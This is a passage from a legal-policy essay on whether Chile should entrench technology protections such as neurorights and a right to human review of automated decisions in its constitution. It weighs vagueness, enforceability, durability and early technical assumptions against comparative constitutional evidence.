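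| California, AB 1883 on monitoring workers (statute) | Low to moderate | Penalty for each violation | Exposed to federal action against state AI laws | Few, because it bans a use as well as a signal |
| Portugal, no single national number (constitution) | Low | The state designed its citizen card around it | In force since 1976 | Linking files requires a shared number |
| Switzerland, limit on embryos (constitution) | Low | Clinics obeyed | Lasted 23 years | Doctors need only embryos they can implant at once |
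| Geneva, digital integrity (cantonal constitution) | High in parts | Mainly against the canton, with no reported judgment | In force since 2023 | Few |
| Greece, personal data (constitution) | Moderate | Independent authority that imposes fines | In force since 2001 | Few |

Portugal's ban, Switzerland's limit and Greece's guarantee have clearly changed what people or institutions had to do. Each names either a specific act or a body responsible for enforcement. The texts that name only an interest, such as mental integrity, have required much less. Precise wording also had a drawback, because the Portuguese and Swiss rules relied on the most specific technical assumptions. Nine rules are too few to prove a pattern, and the newer ones have had little time to work.

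### Vagueness

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "No employer may collect recordings of workers' brains" is a rule, while "technology shall respect mental integrity" is a standard. Ginsburg and Dixon explain that drafters need more time to agree on a rule than on a standard, but people later spend less on lawsuits about its meaning.

A standard can also cover a device that nobody had imagined when it was written. Until a court rules, however, companies have to guess what it allows, so a vague standard mostly restrains companies that are already cautious. A cautious headset maker might decide not to use Chilean customers' recordings to improve its software, even if doing so would be harmless, while a careless one might go ahead because a lawsuit is unlikely.

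In *Acerca de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral* (2021), Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák of the Universidad de Chile object that the 2021 clause does not state who must obey it. They think this omission matters more because people can sue under the clause. They also warn that a separate right for the brain could leave people with less protection, because treaties, statutes and court decisions have developed the content of the older rights but not of the new one. The Emotiv ruling lends some support to this warning because it passed over the existing guarantee of personal data protection.

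Drafters often leave the details to a later statute, which seems to avoid the choice between rules and standards. Ginsburg and Dixon checked 981 national constitutions for 120 topics that drafters might leave to ordinary law, such as the qualifications for citizenship, and found that 59% left at least one of them. Drafters do this mainly because they can't agree or because they fear that a decision made now will turn out to be wrong. The second reason fits neurotechnology well, since a later legislature will know more and can reverse its own mistakes by an ordinary vote. Deferral also seems to help constitutions last. In Ginsburg and Dixon's statistical model, each additional clause deferring to ordinary law was associated with a roughly 5% lower risk that a country would replace its constitution. The model accounts for wealth, democracy and several other factors, but the correlation doesn't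 prove that deferral is the cause.

Leaving details to a statute works best when the constitution settles something itself. Haiti's 1950 constitution left the rules on voting to a statute, but it let women vote in municipal elections until the statute came and required the statute to keep giving women the vote. Australia's constitution set temporary rules for federal elections until parliament passed its own. Parliament replaced one set after a year and another after seventeen years, and the long wait did no practical harm.

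Leaving details to later legislation works badly when no rule applies in the meantime. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed new political parties, but the law they needed never came into force. Ginsburg and Dixon think this deepened the deadlock that preceded the 1973 coup. Leaving too much to later legislation is also a problem. By one count, Brazil's 1988 constitution called for 314 new laws and 56 complementary acts, and a fragmented Congress left many of them unwritten.

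Chile's clause has neither a deadline nor an interim rule, and an interim rule seems more valuable. Iraq's constitution required a committee to propose amendments within four months, but politicians took nearly a year just to form the committee. A legislature can miss a deadline as easily as it can ignore a duty without one, but the delay does much less damage if a workable interim rule applies.

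### Enforceability

A clear right may still change nothing. The best evidence on this comes from the legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, who compared the rights in constitutions with what governments do. Their data, described in *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights*, cover the constitutions of 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. They focused on eight rights: free speech, freedom from torture, freedom of movement, education, healthcare, freedom of religion, joining a union and forming a political party.

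For each right they made four comparisons, each more demanding than the last:

1. They compared countries that had the right in their constitution with countries that did not.
2. They compared each country that added the right with itself, over the five years before and after.
3. They added a control group of countries that did not change the same right during the same eleven years.
4. They used a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors, to allow for other changes that might explain the result.

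The right to unionize passed all four tests. Workers' freedom to organize improved in countries that added the right and slowly declined in the control group. Political party rights and religious freedom also improved. Adding the other five rights to constitutions brought little change. Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge that their regressions cannot prove causation. For instance, strong unions might win both a constitutional right and better treatment.

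In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, Chilton and Versteeg argue that because a government controls the police and the army, it will respect an inconvenient right only if violating it has consequences. To impose those consequences, citizens must first agree that the government has violated the right and then act together. Unions, parties and churches can help with both because they already exist, their members trust them, and they lose something themselves when a government breaks the rule. Even so, Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it.

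Enforcing a right against a company is different from enforcing one against a government. In the Emotiv case, the obstacles were finding out what the company did with the recordings, paying for a case and reaching a company in San Francisco. Official resistance was not an obstacle, because Emotiv had no state power and Chile's government had no obvious reason to protect it. The evidence from 194 countries concerns how governments behave, so it does not measure the three obstacles here.

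The argument about organizations still seems to apply. Neurorights are highly individual, since people can wear a headset without belonging to any organization, and they are unlikely to notice if a company sells their recordings. Organizations helped where people did get results. A foundation backed Girardi's lawsuit, and unions pressed for California's ban on emotional monitoring.

Statutes do better on enforcement, because lawmakers can use them to create an agency with a duty to enforce the right. A data protection agency, for example, has inspectors who look for violations and lawyers who pursue them, so customers do not have to. A statute can also let a union or consumer group complain on behalf of people who do not know that a company has harmed them, which Chile's protection action does not allow. A constitution can require an agency too, as Greece's does, but someone still has to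 fund it and appoint its members.

The evidence applies directly to two kinds of duty that fall on the state. One is a mandate to the legislature. Chile's Congress has faced almost no political consequences for leaving the neurorights bill stalled, since no large organization has campaigned for it. The other applies when the government itself uses the technology, for example to watch a refugee camp or refuse a benefit. In that case a constitutional right serves its traditional purpose of restraining the government, but scattered individuals will struggle to enforce it.

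### Durability

Constitutions don't last as long as people tend to assume. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton find in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half survive for more than nineteen years. More than 900 have appeared since the United States adopted its own in 1789, and Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, count only 14 that have lasted 100 years.

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* finds that a constitution tends to last longer if the public takes part in making it, it contains a fair amount of detail, and lawmakers can amend it without too much difficulty. Norway's constitution of 1814, the second oldest in force, has all three features. Norwegian scholars have counted 316 amendments, made in 67 different years. Each amendment needs a two-thirds vote in parliament, after an election has given voters a chance to react. The original text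 barred Jews from the country, and parliament removed that ban in 1851. If parliament had been unable to make such corrections, Norwegians would have had more reason to replace the whole document.

This complicates the usual argument for entrenchment, that a new right should be hard to remove. If the whole constitution is hard to change, a frustrated country may replace it, and the new drafters may leave the right out. Chile's 2022 draft would have left out the neurorights clause. The figures are for whole constitutions, so they are weak evidence of how long any single clause lasts. A clause can be removed earlier by amendment or carried over into the next constitution.

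Entrenchment is also weaker in practice than in theory. Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, found that most democratic constitutions are frequently revised. Their drafters often write specific texts and keep updating them, partly to limit how freely judges and officials can apply them. Portugal has done this with its article on computers.

In *Tiered Constitutional Design*, Dixon and Landau favour a compromise in which most provisions are fairly easy to amend and a few are harder. For technology, this would mean making principles harder to amend than numbers and procedures. Switzerland, for example, could have made its general protection against misuse of reproductive medicine harder to amend than its limit on embryos.

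Even then, a provision can stay in a constitution without having any effect. Brazil's 1988 constitution capped real interest rates at 12% a year, but in 1991 the Supreme Federal Court held that the cap did not apply until Congress passed a law to implement it. Congress removed the cap in 2003, after it had been in the constitution for fifteen years without limiting what lenders charged. The Swiss limit on embryos, by contrast, had its full effect until voters changed it.

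One way to measure a protection's durability is by what a hostile government would have to do to make it useless. Such a government could make Chile's instruction about the brain useless by continuing to do nothing. It could weaken the data protection law by postponing it again, cutting the agency's budget or leaving its board empty, much of which would not require repealing any of the duties. To defeat a constitutional rule that people can use directly, it would have to persuade the courts or win enough votes to amend the constitution.

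### Early technical assumptions

In 1980 the British writer David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, he wrote, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). In his example, a government in 1908 could have shaped how people used cars, but hardly anyone could have foreseen the air pollution.

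Entrenchment adds a second difficulty because it makes the law hard to change too. Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed, and he favoured decisions that people could revise as evidence came in, an approach that fits statutes better than constitutions.

Supporters of entrenchment can argue instead that a principle is easiest to impose on an industry in its early years, when it is small and has few lobbyists. Chile's amendment passed with no votes against it, whereas a trade group for large technology companies reportedly won a narrower definition of neural data in Colorado. If a principle were adopted early, companies and their investors would also know it before they designed their products. These are good reasons to settle a broad principle early, but not technical definitions.

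Old laws contain many assumptions that nobody noticed when they were written. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance, mentions that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel and that many states made it a crime to leave a car unattended. Both rules made sense until ships and cars could steer themselves. Drafters usually try to avoid such problems with technology-neutral wording.

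Neutral wording also has limits. *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing* explains that the American Copyright Act uses it so that Congress need not revise the law for every invention. The company Aereo gave each customer a separate tiny antenna for watching television online and argued that it was only supplying equipment. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2014 after comparing Aereo with cable television, though the neutral wording did not settle whether the two were comparable. The Australian legal scholar Bennett Moses concludes that neutral drafting can treat existing technologies properly but cannot keep a law fair as technology changes. In her view, that requires institutions that keep adjusting the law, and a sentence in a constitution cannot replace them.

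Wording can also become so neutral that it adds nothing, so a new clause needs specific content if it is to matter. If drafters replace "brain activity" with "the mind", and then "the mind" with "the person", they arrive at the right to physical and psychological integrity that Chile already had. Zaror Miralles and colleagues would welcome this, since they think judges should apply existing rights to new technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues, about American law, that a tested legal system rarely needs special rules for new inventions.

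A clause can be specific about what one person or organization owes another, as in Portugal's right to see the information that others hold about you. If it does not specify the technology, it can add to existing rights without going out of date quickly.

### A worked example: human review

Suppose Chile wanted to guarantee that a person can have a human review a decision made by AI. Marta, for example, applies for a rent subsidy. The ministry's software refuses it because a database wrongly lists a flat as hers, and no official looks at her application. The constitution could contain this text:

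> Anyone significantly affected by a decision has the right to have a person review it, if no person examined their case beforehand. The reviewer shall hear the affected person, give reasons and have the power to change the decision. Congress shall regulate this right by statute within two years and may not remove these guarantees. While no such statute is in force, whoever made the decision shall complete the review within 30 days of a request.

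The drafters would also have to add the right to the list in article 20, or Marta could not use the protection action to enforce it.

The statute would then define the terms and create the means of enforcement:

1. A decision significantly affects someone if it concerns their benefits, job, credit, housing, education, health care or insurance, or matters to them as much as these do.
2. A person has examined a case only if they looked at the individual's information, could reject the software's result and recorded their reasons. The organization must prove this.
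3. The organization tells the individual that no person examined the case and explains how to request a free review. If the decision stops a payment the individual already receives, the payment continues until the review ends.
4. The Personal Data Protection Agency supervises ministries and companies, can fine them, and can order them to reconsider a whole group of decisions. Unions and consumer associations can complain to it about a system without naming a victim.
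5. Three years after the statute takes effect, the agency publishes an evaluation. Congress must vote on whether to change the statute within a year of that, and must repeat the process every five years. The statute stays in force in the meantime.

A regulation, which the government can change without a vote in Congress, would cover the parts most likely to go out of date. It would set the wording of the notice, the records that organizations keep about their software, and the number of cases one reviewer may handle in a day. It would also require the agency to test reviewers by adding cases with known mistakes to their work, and to publish the share they catch. The agency would review the regulation every two years.

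Belisario and colleagues argue that neither constitutions nor statutes suit fast-moving technology, and they prefer technical guidelines and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under official supervision and regulators adjust the rules as they learn. These methods would suit the test of reviewers. But an authority can enforce guidelines only if a statute gives it the power, as the ISP's conclusion about Girardi's headset showed.

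### The example on the four tests

The constitutional text is vague about what "significantly affects" means. Marta's case is easy, but a bank that slightly lowered a customer's credit limit could not be sure whether the right applied until Congress passed the statute, and an online shop that closed a seller's account might still be unsure afterwards. The word "examined" is riskier. An official who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day has arguably examined nothing, but a ministry would disagree. The statute addresses this by requiring recorded reasons and placing the burden of proof on the organization.

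The right is unusually easy to enforce in court, even though the protection action has no evidence stage. Marta's judge would only have to ask the ministry for the name of the person who reviewed her application and a document giving their reasons. Chilean judges would still lack effective penalties against foreign companies, so people would depend on the agency and its fines.

The last sentence makes the text more durable than the 2021 clause. If a later government persuaded Congress to repeal the statute, the 30-day rule would automatically apply again. The government could instead keep the statute and underfund the agency, in which case Marta would lose the inspectors but could still go to court. The government could also pass a new statute under which reviewers spent ten seconds on each case. The Constitutional Court could strike down that statute because the reviewer must hear the person,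 although judges might accept very thin reasons.

The wording does not mention AI. A right limited to AI would not have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme, which relied on arithmetic. From 2015 the scheme demanded repayments from welfare claimants, many of whom owed nothing, after a computer had averaged their annual income over the year. A tribunal rejected the method in individual cases from 2017, but the government kept using it until late 2019. Because individual review can fail to stop a faulty method, the statute lets the agency order a ministry to reconsider many decisions at once.

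The word "person" still contains one technical assumption. If the purpose of a review is to find mistakes, requiring a person assumes that people are good at finding them. Officials often defer to a computer's answer, and separate software might soon catch more wrongful refusals than a tired official does. A constitutional requirement of human review could then protect people less well than software review would, much as the Swiss limit on embryos did once doctors could test them. If the purpose is to make someone answer to Marta for refusing her, requiring a person is a moral choice and will not go out of date in the same way. The drafters could protect both purposes by letting software assist the reviewer, which the proposed text allows.

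### Statute alone, or a constitutional right?

The first argument for relying on a statute alone is that Chile already has much of one. In 2021, Zaror Miralles and colleagues wrote that the data protection bill would let people object to decisions based only on automated processing of their data. Where people could not object, they could still ask for human intervention, give their view and request a review. Law 21.719 kept a right of this kind, which should apply from October 2027. The statute and the regulation contain most of what would help Marta: the notice, the continued payments, the agency and the test of reviewers.

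Nobody in Chile will know how well human review works until organizations have done it for a few years. Congress could wait for the agency's first evaluation, correct the statute and then decide whether to entrench what had worked. Brazil followed roughly this order with data protection. Entrenching the right today would mean choosing the word "person" before seeing any test results. A good statute could also lose support if opponents had to accept it as permanent.

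The case for putting this protection in the constitution is that the government itself makes the decisions. A government has little to gain by protecting a headset company, but it saves money when software refuses subsidies and no official has to review the refusals. It also proposes the statute and funds the agency. In a year of spending cuts, a majority could exempt the benefits office with a single article in a budget law, and the people harmed would be poor, scattered and often unaware that software had decided their case. Constitutional rights exist largely for conflicts like this, where the majority is one of the parties.

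The case is stronger while ministries still employ people who can review applications. Once ministries have dismissed these staff and reorganized around software, restoring the right would mean hiring and training people again, and governments would resist the cost. A constitutional duty would force ministries to keep some of that capacity. Chilton and Versteeg's evidence gives reason to expect only modest results, because benefit claimants are not organized. The protection action and unions' power to complain would only partly make up for this.

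These arguments support different answers for ministries and companies. Customers can rely on the majority to regulate companies at least some of the time, so the statute seems sufficient for them. Marta, however, needs protection from the majority's own administration. A better draft would therefore limit the constitutional sentence to decisions by public bodies and leave banks, employers and online shops to the statute. This would also make the clause easier to apply, since a judge would not have to decide whether a shop that closed someone's account had breached the constitution.
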